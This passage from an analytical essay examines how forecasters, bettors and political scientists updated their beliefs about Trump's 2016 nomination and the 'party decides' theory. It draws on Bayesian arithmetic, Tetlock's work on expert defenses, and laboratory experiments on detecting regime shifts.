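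Silver raised the odds sevenfold, more than any increase in the table, so by this standard he did not respond too slowly after August. His starting figure of 2 percent is about what a forecaster nearly certain of the theory would give.

The 0.35 is the number most open to dispute. In July Trump had the support of 17 percent of Republicans in a very crowded field, and a forecaster might have given him only a 0.15 chance even if the theory was wrong. The July forecast would then be 3.3 percent, so it is hard to fault anyone severely for saying 2 percent that month. The January forecast does not depend on the 0.35, and a forecaster who was at 12 percent by then must have had either very high trust in the theory or a low opinion of the polls.

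### Silver's post-mortem

Silver eventually reached a similar conclusion. In March 2016 he told WNYC Studios that he didn't feel that bad about his early skepticism. But he conceded that there had been only 10 to 15 nominations since voters began choosing the nominees, and that something failing to happen in 12 tries is much weaker evidence than its failing to happen in a thousand games. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1 in 14, or about 7 percent, after 12 straight failures, and at about 0.1 percent after a thousand.

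On May 18 Silver published *How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump*. An earlier essay had blamed three wrong assumptions, but this time he wrote, as Business Insider reported, "We didn't just get unlucky." He thought most of the problem might have been that he had no statistical model. By printing his "subjective odds" as percentages, FiveThirtyEight had made them look more precise than they were. He had not built a model because the modern process dates only from 1972 and the data are spotty. Morris concluded that Silver might not have done much better by relying more on so small a record. That is probably right about a model fitted to past nominations, but the calculation above needs no such data. To do it, Silver would have had to state how likely he thought the theory was to fail.

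Silver also argued that history made Trump an underdog but offered too few cases to justify such a low number. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) gave the revised starting figure as 10 to 12 percent. One of Wang's readers explained that the figure came from six or eight earlier candidates whom Silver had counted as resembling Trump, none of whom had won. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 8 after zero wins in six cases and 1 in 10 after zero in eight.

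The same reader pointed out that Laplace's rule begins from an even chance, which is generous to any one candidate in a field of about 16. Silver could equally have begun from 1 in 16. If that starting chance gets the same weight as Laplace's two imaginary cases, zero wins in six or eight gives 1.3 to 1.6 percent, close to the figure he was apologizing for. For a man leading the polls, 1 in 16 seems too low and an even chance too high, so the right starting chance probably lies between them. Eight cases are too few to settle where. Another reader doubted that the cases were comparable at all, since they included Jesse Jackson and Gary Hart as well as Gingrich and Cain.

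Silver traced his overconfidence to 2011, when he criticized experts for writing off Cain and argued that they underestimated the chance that their predictions might be wrong. Cain left the race a month later, and Silver later said he had "over-learned" the lesson. "I'd turn out to be the overconfident expert," he wrote. Using the invented numbers, if a candidate like Cain loses 98 percent of the time when the theory holds and 65 percent of the time when it does not, his loss should have raised Silver's trust in the theory from 90 percent to roughly 93.

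Silver also warned against overcorrecting and giving the next candidate who resembles Trump better odds than he deserves. By the same arithmetic, Trump's nomination on its own cuts trust in the theory from 90 to 34 percent. If that lower trust carries over to the next race, a similar candidate should start at about 24 percent, which is more than four times Trump's starting figure but still makes the candidate an underdog.

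### Disagreeable evidence and admired theories

Wang thought motive was part of the problem. In January, before anyone had voted, Wang (2016) wrote in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* that analysts' commitment to *The Party Decides* had made it hard for them to accept the polls. In his May post for the Princeton Election Consortium, he called this motivated reasoning, the tendency to reject evidence because its conclusion is unwelcome. He said FiveThirtyEight's writers found Trump disagreeable and had retreated "gradually and grudgingly" from their theory of his inevitable doom.

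A slow retreat is weak evidence for this charge, because the forecaster in the top row of the table would also retreat slowly, whatever he thought of Trump. Better evidence would be a forecaster weighing the same facts differently for different candidates. One of Wang's readers wondered what FiveThirtyEight would have written if Bush had had Trump's poll numbers. In December, Silver argued that Trump's supporters were a small share of the whole public, which supports Wang because the same argument applied to every Republican. Silver's sevenfold revision is evidence against Wang. Both explanations may be true, and we can't tell from published forecasts alone how much each contributed.

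Wang was also suspicious of the new starting figure. He agreed with Silver about the missing model, but wrote that the move up from 2 percent "goes high enough to reduce embarrassment" while staying low enough to be credible. He doubted that Silver would have published any revision if Trump had lost. This is a serious objection to judging a prior after the event. It applies equally to the numbers in the table, so comparing the rows is more informative than any single row.

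Wang's own remedy was to rely on polls where possible and keep modeling separate. That had worked for him in January 2016, but it failed in November, when he gave Hillary Clinton a 99 percent chance of the presidency. Gelman and Azari (2017), in *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election*, point out that the polls missed her share of the vote by only about two percentage points. In their view, Wang's mistake was to ignore the possibility that many pollsters would err in the same direction, even though it had happened before. A forecaster who uses only polls still depends on a theory about how polls go wrong, and Wang's 99 percent assumed that they had no large shared error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he had allowed a 20 percent chance of a shared error large enough to make the race even. His forecast would have been 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89 percent.

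Gelman, a statistician, and Azari, a political scientist, thought the prestige of *The Party Decides* was one reason Silver and other analysts were so quick to rule Trump out. They admitted that most social scientists, themselves included, had been tempted to do the same. If they were right, a forecaster could have misjudged Trump without disliking him, just by putting more trust in an admired book than a few contests could justify.

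Shortly before the general election, Gelman also explained why choosing a better procedure doesn't easily fix the problem. Forecasters who use their own judgment are open to biases and bad incentives, such as a wish not to underrate Trump a second time. Those who commit in advance to an algorithm may have to accept an estimate they know is absurd. Updating too quickly makes forecasts bounce around with every poll, while updating too slowly keeps them stuck at their starting point. The two-hypothesis calculation is a partial compromise. It uses a fixed rule for the arithmetic, but the forecaster has to decide how much to trust the theory, and others can challenge that judgment once it is written down.

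### Did the bettors move too much?

The bettors are open to the opposite criticism, that they moved too much, because their odds on Trump swung back and forth. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019; journal version 2021) developed a test for excessive swings that doesn't require knowing the right odds on any day. It builds on the rule behind the Iowa calculation in the previous section, that a consistent forecaster's probability equals the probability he expects, on average, to hold later.

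Call today's probability p and tomorrow's q. Because the average of q is p, the average of (q − p)² works out to the average of q² minus p². Now measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero when the answer is known. The average drop in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), also works out to the average of q² minus p². A rational forecaster's expected movement therefore equals his expected gain in certainty on every day, and the same is true of the totals. Since no uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, the expected sum of all the squared changes is

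prior × (1 − prior).

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a bet that both will be heads. The prior is 25 percent. Half the time the first toss is tails and the probability drops to zero, a squared change of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. The average total is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The total in a single case can be well above or below the average, but a forecaster whose totals are consistently above it is changing his mind too much.

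On the eve of the Iowa caucuses the bettors had Trump at 50 percent, so the expected total of their squared changes was 0.25. The day after, The Conversation had him at 26 percent. He was back to about 40 after New Hampshire, according to SBC News' *Betfair* (2016), and at about 71 after Nevada. The squares of those three changes alone add up to 0.17. Uncertainty fell by about 0.04 over the same weeks, from 0.25 to 0.21, so the total movement was about four times the drop in uncertainty.

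Rubio's odds are even harder to defend. Within days of his third-place finish in Iowa, Betfair's odds on him were as short as 1.51, so a winning $1 bet returned $1.51 including the stake, which implies a 66 percent chance of the nomination. Trump had lost Iowa to Cruz by 28 percent to 24. *Trump presidency faces longer odds after Iowa, betting sites say* (Athavaley, 2016) quoted the head of political odds at the bookmaker Ladbrokes, who thought the result might be the first sign of the Trump bubble bursting. The pattern fits the finding in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) that people, including bettors, react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

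Some of the recovery in Trump's odds came from real news. In a debate before the New Hampshire primary, Rubio kept repeating the same scripted attack on President Obama, and he went on to finish fifth. The Conversation reported that his price plummeted after the debate. A bettor who moved to Rubio after Iowa and back to Trump a week later may have been responding sensibly to events. The fall in Trump's odds after Iowa, taken alone, was also consistent with rational betting.

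The largest swing came in April. When Cruz won Wisconsin, Trump's chance on PredictWise fell from nearly 80 percent to about 50, according to the New Statesman (2016). He then needed 63 percent of the remaining delegates whom the rules could bind to a candidate. His chance on Betfair was 47 percent, and the day before the vote its odds implied an 80 percent chance of a contested convention, the National Constitution Center reported. A month later he was at 96 percent. The reported figures from Iowa onward were 50, 26, 40, 71, 81, 74, 80, 50, 96 and 100. Their squared changes add up to about 0.50, twice the expected 0.25, and the fall to 50 and rise to 96 account for three fifths of that total.

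A total twice the average proves very little. A rational bettor's total can't be negative and must average 0.25, so it can reach 0.50 almost half the time, but not more than half. For a prior of 50 percent, Augenblick and Rabin's proofs let them call a single case irrational with 95 percent confidence only if the total exceeds about 2.07. From simulations, they suspect the true limit is nearer 1.31, still far above 0.50.

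The calculation also has flaws that push the total up. The prices come from several sites, so differences between sites get counted as changes in belief. Reporters also tend to write about odds that have just jumped. A complete daily series from one exchange would remove these problems, though it would pick up small movements that the reported figures miss.

Starting the count in August gives a misleading comparison that makes the bettors look worse. From 11 percent, the expected total movement is about 0.10, and the actual total is about 0.57. But a forecaster who stayed at 11 percent until the last day and then learned that Trump had won would have a total of 0.79. Movement is usually large when an unlikely event happens, and people chose to study this race because its result was unlikely.

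The test can't be used against the pundits, who are accused of moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin show this with a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe. Suppose he starts at 50 percent with a hundred days to go. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and if he survives them all, the squared changes add up to less than 0.003. The forecaster has updated correctly but hardly moved on any single day. Likewise, analysts who expected some outrage to finish Trump should have raised his odds a little for every week that passed without a collapse. Silver reportedly cut Trump's odds in October, which makes sense only if recent bad news outweighed his survival up to then.

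The test works much better with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to nearly 300 questions about world events, using forecasts that Mellers and her colleagues collected from more than three thousand people between 2011 and 2014. On average the forecasters moved 20 percent more than they should have, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In Betfair's sports markets, prices moved by about the right amount once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that were probably noise. This is some reason to think election bettors also move by about the right amount, though sports bettors get far more practice.

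For the main version of their test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend enough cases for the squared changes to total at least 3. That takes about twelve nominations if each begins at even odds, and more than thirty if each begins at 10 percent. Wood's comparison of polls and betting prices covered five nominations.

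## Was the theory wrong, or had its conditions stopped holding?

The forecast that Trump would lose assumed that party insiders usually get the nominee they want when they agree on someone, and that Republican insiders would agree in time for 2016. Trump's win shows that at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which one. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A failed prediction counts against the whole group of assumptions behind it, so a defender of the central assumption can always blame another. Much of the debate after 2016 was about which assumption had failed.

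### The replies after 2016

Noel, who had given Trump "literally no chance," blamed the Republican Party. "Trump didn't win. The party lost," he said in *Did the Parties Decide?*, a July 2016 interview with Georgetown College. He had expected Rubio to win, because Rubio looked acceptable both to party regulars, who loved Bush and loathed Cruz, and to conservatives, who felt the opposite. He conceded that he and his co-authors had "clearly overstated how easy it was" for a party to agree.

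In their 2016 article, the four authors named three developments that had weakened insiders' control. New political media let candidates reach voters directly, large amounts of early money let them keep running without broad support in the party, and conflict between factions made agreement harder. Cohen and colleagues had already raised the media explanation in their article on the 2008 race, so it was not a new excuse.

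The political scientist Wayne Steger had published a narrower version of the theory before Trump ran. In *The Second Great Populist Wave in the turbulent 2016 presidential nominations*, Steger (2017) recalls arguing in 2013 and 2015 that insiders have influence only when the party is united and an available candidate already has majority support in national polls years before the voting. The Republicans of 2016 met neither condition. Steger then added populism, by which he mainly meant anger at party establishments. Angry voters pay less attention to party leaders, and an endorsement may even hurt a candidate with them.

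Leaders' endorsements are also supposed to work through activists, who supply a campaign's volunteers. *The activists decide* (Noel, 2018) examined whether activists had followed their leaders, using Huffington Post/YouGov surveys from July and September 2015 and January 2016. Each survey covered 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats who had worked in politics, held a party or public office, or done at least two activities such as giving money and phoning voters. The share of Republican activists who did not rule out supporting Trump rose from 72.7 percent to 77.4 and then 82.0. More of them ruled out Bush, who had among the most endorsements.

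These activists knew that most of the party found Trump unacceptable, so many of them had heard the leaders' message and ignored it. Even so, activists probably were not the reason he won the nomination. Caucuses depend on activists more than primaries do, and Trump did much worse in caucuses than in primaries. Cruz and Sanders, who were more popular with activists than with leaders, did very well in caucuses. Noel warned against drawing firm conclusions from two parties in a single year.

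### What would refute each version?

A theory that fits every result is useless to a forecaster, so the revised versions need a check on what they rule out.

| Version | Result that would refute it | Has it happened since 1980? |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders settle every nomination (the usual reading in 2015) | A candidate they oppose wins | Yes, Trump in 2016 |
| Insiders settle it if they agree before Iowa | The candidate they agreed on loses | No |
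| Insiders settle it if they agree and their candidate has an early majority in the polls (Steger) | Such a candidate loses | No |
| Insiders can also settle it by agreeing after voting starts (Noel in 2020) | They agree late and their candidate loses | Arguably, Rubio in 2016 |
| Insiders lose influence when voters are angry at the establishment (Steger in 2017) | None, unless someone measures the anger beforehand | – |

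Noel's data on endorsements allow a test of the second version. He found that insiders overwhelmingly favored one candidate in every contest since 1980 except the Democratic races of 1988, 2004 and 2008 and the Republican races of 2008 and 2016. Adding the 2020 Democratic race, in which insiders were divided, and the 2024 Republican race, in which they agreed, brings the total to 17 contested nominations. Insiders agreed on a candidate before Iowa in 11 of them, and that candidate won each time.

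Insiders agreed in eight of the nine contests from 1980 to 2000, but in only three of the eight since then: Romney in 2012, Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024. On this evidence, the structural break was in how often insiders agreed, and the link between agreement and victory held. A forecaster in 2015 could have anticipated the change, because insiders had already been divided in three of the last four contests.

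The perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Noel had a stake in the theory and knew who had won when he described the contests as united or divided. It is also still unclear whether insiders' agreement helps a candidate win, because they usually agreed on whoever led the polls. Clinton and Trump, two of the three recent cases, were clear favorites with their voters long before Iowa.

The theory also defines a party so broadly that, as Noel admits, "the party" could be little more than another name for everyone active in politics. Honest Graft's *Biden Decides to Drop Out* counts donors, media figures and voters who support the party among those who pushed Biden out of the 2024 race. If voters belong to the party, then the party decides every nomination and no result could refute the theory.

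### Biden's recovery in 2020

The Democrats entered 2020 with many candidates and no agreed favorite, as the Republicans had four years earlier. Noel had warned in his 2016 interview that the Democrats might be the next to struggle. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist who many party leaders feared would lose the general election, finished first or second in each of the first three contests.

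Then Jim Clyburn, the most senior Black member of Congress and an influential figure in South Carolina, endorsed former vice president Joe Biden, who won that state's primary decisively. Within three days, two of Biden's main rivals, Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar, left the race and endorsed him. Three former party chairs had also endorsed him by then, according to Rakich's *Is the Democratic Party a strong party?* (2024). Biden gained about 36 points in national polls in 14 days (The Christian Science Monitor, *The party strikes back*, 2020). He won Minnesota, where Klobuchar's campaign lent him radio spots and volunteers, and Massachusetts, though he had barely campaigned in either.

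In *Is the Party Deciding?*, Noel (2020) asked whether this late agreement should count as support for the theory, since insiders were supposed to agree before Iowa. He noted that much of the coordination in 1988 and 2004 had also come late. But in 2016 he had said that Republican leaders came around to Rubio "far, far too late." If late agreement confirms the theory when it works but is dismissed as too late when it fails, no outcome can count against the theory. A fair test needs a deadline set in advance.

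Other political scientists were more skeptical. Ryan (2020) thought that party leaders had avoided Sanders but saw little evidence that they had chosen Biden. Adam Hilton, in Good Authority (2020), observed that the endorsements followed events instead of leading them. Both points are fair, but 2020 is still the most informative contest since Trump's first nomination, because insiders rallied to Biden when he seemed close to dropping out. His poll numbers then rose faster than popularity with insiders would explain, though he won South Carolina at almost the same time, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the endorsements from the effect of the win.

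Hilton also thought that Democrats had learned from Trump's victory the importance of uniting behind one candidate. If so, the theory's failure in 2016 helped it succeed in 2020, because party insiders had seen it fail. A forecaster who concluded in 2016 that insiders no longer mattered would have been poorly prepared to predict the 2020 Democratic nomination.

### Trump and Harris in 2024

By the 2024 Iowa caucuses, 54 percent of Republican governors, senators and House members had endorsed a candidate, and 48 percent had endorsed Trump (Good Authority, 2024). That is nearly nine in ten of those who endorsed anyone. Most had endorsed nobody in 2016. John Sides concluded that this time the party had decided.

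The columnist Jonathan Last read the same race in the opposite way. In *The Democratic Party Will Decide If Biden Steps Aside* (2024), he wrote that the Republican Party was a failed institution with no influence over Trump's candidacy. Endorsement counts can't settle the disagreement, because a governor who wants Trump and one who fears his voters would both endorse him. According to *Presidential Nominations in Intra-party Conflict*, which maps networks of endorsers from 1972 to 2020, politicians endorse strategically and don't always reveal whom they prefer. Trump's second contested nomination therefore fits the revised theory but adds little support for the claim that insiders lead and voters follow.

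Biden's replacement by Vice President Kamala Harris is an odder case. After his poor debate on June 27, 2024, five Democratic senators and 34 representatives publicly asked him to leave the race. He withdrew on the afternoon of July 21 and endorsed Harris within half an hour. By the end of the day, Rakich reported, 73 percent of the party's representatives, 66 percent of its senators and 52 percent of its governors had also endorsed her. By the next night she had enough delegates to win the nomination.

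Brookings' *How did Kamala Harris wrap up the Democratic nomination in 32 hours?* (2024) credits the state party chairs, most of whom also led their states' delegations. Two days before Biden withdrew, about 50 state party officials had agreed to line up their delegates behind Harris if he dropped out. This is strong evidence that insiders can still agree quickly. But the primaries were over and delegates chose the nominee, as they had before 1972, so this case can't show whether voters would have followed the insiders.

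Insiders weren't clearly leading opinion in this case either. *The Inverted Congressional Coalitions Behind Biden's 2024 Withdrawal and Harris's Nomination* (2026) tracks 263 Democratic members of Congress and finds that Biden's falling poll numbers drove the opposition to him. The members who endorsed Harris fastest were a different group, closer to Biden's administration and in safer seats. Rakich quotes Dean Phillips, a congressman who ran against Biden, saying that many colleagues had worried about Biden's age for years but kept quiet. Julia Azari told Rakich that informal pressure works only when party leaders share a goal, and Harris was an obvious replacement whom nearly everyone accepted.

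Last wrote in his July 8 column that Biden would "almost certainly" withdraw within two weeks, because the Democratic Party was a strong institution and no longer wanted him. Biden withdrew 13 days later. One correct forecast by one columnist is modest evidence, but it was a real test because the deadline made it possible to prove him wrong.

### When is it reasonable to add a condition?

Scientists often save a theory by changing one of the assumptions around it, and sometimes they are right. Gershman's *How to never be wrong* (2018) opens with the planet Uranus, whose orbit seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams showed that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the irregularities, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, and died believing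 in it. But Vulcan did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the anomaly exactly.

Le Verrier used the same method both times, so we can't judge an attempt to rescue a theory by its method alone. The psychologist Gershman treats the added assumption, which philosophers call an auxiliary hypothesis, like any other belief. A surprising result lowers trust in both the theory and the auxiliary, and trust falls more in whichever was less certain beforehand. This is another way a confident forecaster can keep a theory without motivated reasoning.

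A short calculation applies this to 2016. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 is 90 percent sure that insiders get their way when they agree. Call this claim h. Let a be the assumption that Republican insiders will agree in time. Insiders had agreed in 9 of the 13 contested nominations from 1980 to 2012, and Laplace's rule turns that into a probability of 2 in 3. If h and a are both true, Trump can't win. Gershman's formula, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, gives the trust in h after Trump wins:

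P(h) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(a) × P(h)) = 0.9 × 0.333 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

Here P(a) is the probability of a if h is true. Trust in the theory falls from 90 to 75 percent. If a is equally likely whether or not h is true, the probability that insiders had agreed falls from 67 to 17 percent. These results hold as long as Trump's win is equally probable in every case the formula doesn't rule out. The formula assumes his win is certain in those cases, which is clearly false but doesn't change the answer.

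A forecaster who uses this excuse and thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that insiders won't agree must allow for that when forecasting whether Trump will win. For Trump's chance when insiders cannot stop him, the table uses 0.35, the invented number from the earlier example.

| Chance that insiders agree | Forecast for Trump, July 2015 | Trust in the theory if Trump wins |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
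| 67% | 14% | 75% |
| 33% | 25% | 86% |

Forecasters who gave Trump a real chance beforehand can best excuse the theory afterward. A forecaster who had 90 percent trust in h and was certain that insiders would agree would still have given Trump a 3.5 percent chance. An analyst who said 2 percent left almost no room for a divided party, and so can't later blame the theory's failure on that division. With the lower figure of 0.15 for Trump's chance, the middle forecast is 6 percent, still three times Silver's 2 percent.

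The calculation applies to someone who knows only that Trump won. Anyone who had also seen that insiders never agreed should have stayed 90 percent confident in h, because on these assumptions a divided party is equally likely to nominate Trump whether or not h is true. The revised theory survived 2016 because it made no prediction about that race. By January 2016 most Republican officeholders had endorsed nobody, so a forecaster could have seen that the theory no longer applied and used the polls instead.

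Proposing Neptune was a good way to rescue Newton's theory because astronomers could look for the planet. Researchers can likewise check whether party insiders agree by counting endorsements before Iowa. Voters' anger at the establishment is harder to check this way because Steger documented it with exit polls from the same primaries it was meant to explain. That explanation needs to be tested on a later race, using a measure chosen in advance.

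### The defenses Tetlock recorded

As part of the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock studied how experts explain failed forecasts. The project collected forecasts from hundreds of political experts on hundreds of issues over two decades, according to Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005). Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. A question might ask whether a government would lose strength, keep it or gain it at the next election. Because the answers were numbers, Tetlock could compare them with what happened.

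Experts whose forecasts failed defended their theories in several ways. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it would still happen but later than they had forecast, or that the conditions for their forecast had not been met. Tetlock found that experts who relied heavily on such defenses kept most of their confidence, while the others lowered theirs.

Similar versions of all three defenses appeared in the debate about Trump. Noel thought it at least plausible that if Republicans had united behind one insider, Trump would have been a strong challenger who lost, like Sanders. He also thought the party had come around to Rubio too late. And the main reply, that insiders decide only when they agree, is a claim that the theory's conditions were not met. These similarities don't make Noel wrong. Le Verrier could also have said that the conditions for Newton's prediction had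 not been met, and in the case of Neptune he would have been right.

The defenses do most harm when the original forecast was vague. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and that a forecast that holds "all else equal" is hard to refute because all else is never equal outside a laboratory. In the summer of 2015, a user of *The Party Decides* could have avoided this by writing down what share of Republican officeholders had to endorse one candidate before Iowa for the theory to apply, how likely that was, and what odds to give Trump if it didn't happen.

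## What do experiments show about noticing that the rules have changed?

A forecaster who has written down the conditions under which a theory applies still has to notice when they stop holding. People can miss a real change or see one that isn't happening. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives an example of each. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market. A decade later, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers shifting toward an X-ray manufacturing method, concluded that the industry was changing for good, and moved large resources of its own toward that method, but the change did not come.

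We can't tell from cases like these which mistake is more common, because nobody knows what the right odds were. For the same reason, Silver's critics can't prove he moved too slowly. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds, so the right answer can be calculated.

### An urn that may change

Massey and Wu recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago, at least half of whom had taken three or more courses in mathematics or statistics. In each round, a computer drew ten balls, one at a time, starting from a mostly red urn. Before every draw, there was a fixed chance that it would switch to a mostly blue urn for the rest of the round. After each ball, the subjects typed the probability that the computer had switched. The screen displayed the chance of a switch and the mix of colors in both urns throughout. At the end of the round, the subjects learned whether and when the switch had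 happened, and the program paid them according to the squared error of their answers, the same measure of error used in the Brier score.

The chance of a switch before each draw, q, ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. The reliability of a ball, d, is a likelihood ratio, the probability of drawing a blue ball from the blue urn divided by the probability of drawing one from the red urn. If the red urn holds 60 percent red balls and the blue urn holds 60 percent blue balls, d is 1.5 and one ball is weak evidence. If those shares are 90 percent, d is 9. A setting with a low q is stable, and one with a low d is noisy. For a forecaster in 2015, the red urn would correspond to a party whose insiders decide the nomination, the blue urn to a party whose insiders have lost control, and each ball to a new poll.

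Let P be the probability of a switch that the subject gave after the last ball. The computer may have switched since then, so before the next ball the probability rises to P + q(1 − P), and the probability that it has not switched falls to (1 − q)(1 − P). The new odds of a switch are therefore

[P + q(1 − P)] / [(1 − q)(1 − P)],

multiplied by d if the next ball is blue or divided by d if it is red.

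Suppose the subject starts at P = 0 and sees one blue ball. With q = 0.01 and d = 1.5, the odds of a switch are 0.01/0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.015, so the probability is 1.5 percent. With q = 0.1 and d = 9, the odds are 0.1/0.9 × 9 = 1, so the probability is 50 percent.

The same rule covers the earlier calculation for January 2016. With P = 0, q = 0.1 and d = 5, it gives the same 36 percent chance that the theory had failed.

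### What subjects do instead

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) repeated the task with 30 people in their main experiment, partly in a brain scanner. They fitted a version of the rule that let each subject's q and d differ from the true values. On average, subjects behaved as if the chance of a switch were about 0.037 when it was 0.01, and 0.065 when it was 0.10. They multiplied the odds by about 2 after a blue ball that should have multiplied them by 1.5, and by only 3.5 after one that should have multiplied them by 9.

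The table puts those averages into the formula for one blue ball, starting from P = 0.

| Setting | Noisy balls (d = 1.5) | Clear balls (d = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable (q = 0.01) | Correct 1.5%, subjects 7% | Correct 8%, subjects 12% |
| Unstable (q = 0.1) | Correct 14%, subjects 12% | Correct 50%, subjects 20% |

The correct answers run from 1.5 to 50 percent, while a subject with the average distortions would answer between 7 and 20. A second blue ball makes the errors larger in the two extreme settings. The correct answer is then 3.7 percent in the stable, noisy setting, where the subject would say 19, and 92 percent in the unstable, clear setting, where the subject would say 54.

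Massey and Wu named this pattern system neglect. People focus on the latest signals and give too little weight to how reliable the signals are or how often the system changes. Someone who reacts to a blue ball in much the same way in every setting will overreact where a blue ball means little and underreact where it means a lot.

The idea comes from the psychologists Griffin and Tversky, who had studied a problem in which nothing changes. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70 percent of the time, and the question is which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is stronger evidence for heads than getting four in five, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is 4 in the long run and 3 in the short one. The long run makes a heads-biased coin about 30 times as probable as a tails-biased one, and the short run makes it about 13 times as probable.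 Yet the short run looks more convincing, because people respond to the high proportion of heads and give too little weight to the size of the sample.

The evidence for overreaction is weaker than the evidence for underreaction. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, the median subject underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings and overreacted in the other. In the clearest and least stable setting, subjects should have raised their probabilities by 23 points after a blue ball, but the median rise was 12. The theory concerns differences between settings, so a group can underreact everywhere and still fit it, as long as the group underreacts most where change is likely and the signals are clear. Thirty-seven of 48 comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction. The replication and a later experiment with 240 students both found outright overreaction in the stable, noisy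 settings.

Sam Wang estimated that a major party upheaval happens once every 40 to 50 years, or once in ten to twelve presidential elections. That puts q near 0.1, at the unstable end of the replication's range. A single summer poll was a noisy signal, but a lead that had lasted nearly six months was a fairly clear one. On those assumptions, system neglect predicts underreaction. With q = 0.1 and d = 5, someone with the average distortions in the replication would have put the chance that the theory had failed at about 16 percent, while Bayes' rule gives 36 percent. With the earlier figures for Trump's chances, 5 percent if the theory held and 60 percent if it had failed, that person would have given him a 14 percent chance instead of 25 percent.

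Silver was at 12 or 13 percent that month. The match is suggestive at most, because most of the inputs are invented and a smaller q would reverse the prediction. But the example shows that a forecaster could get close to Silver's number without disliking Trump or being nearly certain of the theory, just by making the mistakes that ordinary subjects make in urn experiments. The bettors, at 34 percent, were above even the correct answer in this example, so system neglect doesn't explain their forecast.

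Wang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between subjects' distortions of q and their distortions of d, though with 30 people the test could easily have missed a modest one. If the result holds, an analyst who is good at judging polls may still be poor at judging how often the rules of nominations change.

### Does practice help?

In the 2005 experiment the values of q and d changed after every round, so subjects had little chance to get used to any one setting. They improved only during the first few rounds. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave subjects more practice with a single setting by assigning each of 240 students to one of the 12 settings for 20 rounds. They again told the students after every round when the switch had happened.

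The students earned $11.05 on average. Perfect use of Bayes' rule would have earned $12.95, and answering 50 percent every time would have earned $8. Earnings rose slightly from the first four rounds to the last four. But earnings also depended on luck in which balls were drawn, and once Li and colleagues compared each student with a perfect Bayesian who saw the same balls, the overall improvement was no longer statistically significant. Fifty-five percent of the students improved, which is hard to distinguish from the 50 percent expected by chance.

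System neglect faded only a little. Over the whole experiment, 43 of the 48 comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction, and 40 still did in the last four rounds. Students learned most in the settings where the balls gave clear evidence. They reacted too weakly there at first and gradually reacted more.

To find out why people learn better in some settings than in others, Li and colleagues replaced Bayes' rule with a cruder rule that people might use. It adds a fixed number of points to the answer after every blue ball and changes the answer by another fixed number after every red one. This works surprisingly well if the numbers suit the setting. The best step after a blue ball is 5 points in the noisiest and most stable setting, and 58 in the clearest and least stable one. They then took the steps that would have earned the most in one round and tried them on other rounds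 in the same setting.

When each ball gave clear evidence and switches were rare, the best steps for a typical round also worked well in other rounds. In one example, the best steps for a single round earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80 when applied to the others. In a middling setting, with d = 3 and q = 0.1, the best steps for one round averaged 22 cents on the others and lost 64 cents on one of them. Students learned more in settings where what worked in one round also worked in others. What Silver learned from Herman Cain's collapse did not apply to the next contested Republican race.

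Political forecasters also get far less practice than these students, who completed 20 rounds in one session. There were only 16 contested nominations in the 40 years from 1972 to 2012. Li and colleagues note that the students got immediate, clear feedback, whereas feedback in ordinary life tends to be late and ambiguous. For settings where single cases mislead, they suggest keeping better records, waiting before reacting to an apparent change, or adopting fixed rules that limit a decision-maker's freedom, but their experiment did not test any of these remedies. Beugoms kept records of past forecasts, but we can't conclude from one forecaster's success that the records were the reason for it.

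### Weak signals and strong ones

Most earlier laboratory work had concluded that people change their minds too little. Augenblick and colleagues thought this conclusion depended on which signals researchers had tried. They point out that Benjamin's 2019 survey covers about 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers, and that none of those papers showed subjects an individual two-way signal weaker than a draw from the 60:40 urn. Forecasters spend much of their time on weaker evidence than that, such as one more poll in a long campaign.

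Their first experiment, with 500 people recruited online, used two decks of cards and no possibility of a switch between them. The computer picked the green deck or the purple deck with equal probability and showed the subject the suit of one card from it. The purple deck might hold 51 percent diamonds and the green deck 49 percent, or the gap might be as wide as 95 percent and 5 percent. The decks had unusual sizes, such as 337 cards, to make the arithmetic harder. Nearly everyone changed their answers in the right direction, but many changed them by the wrong amount.

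Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength of a signal, S, as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. The strength that subjects acted on was, on average,

0.88 × S^0.76.

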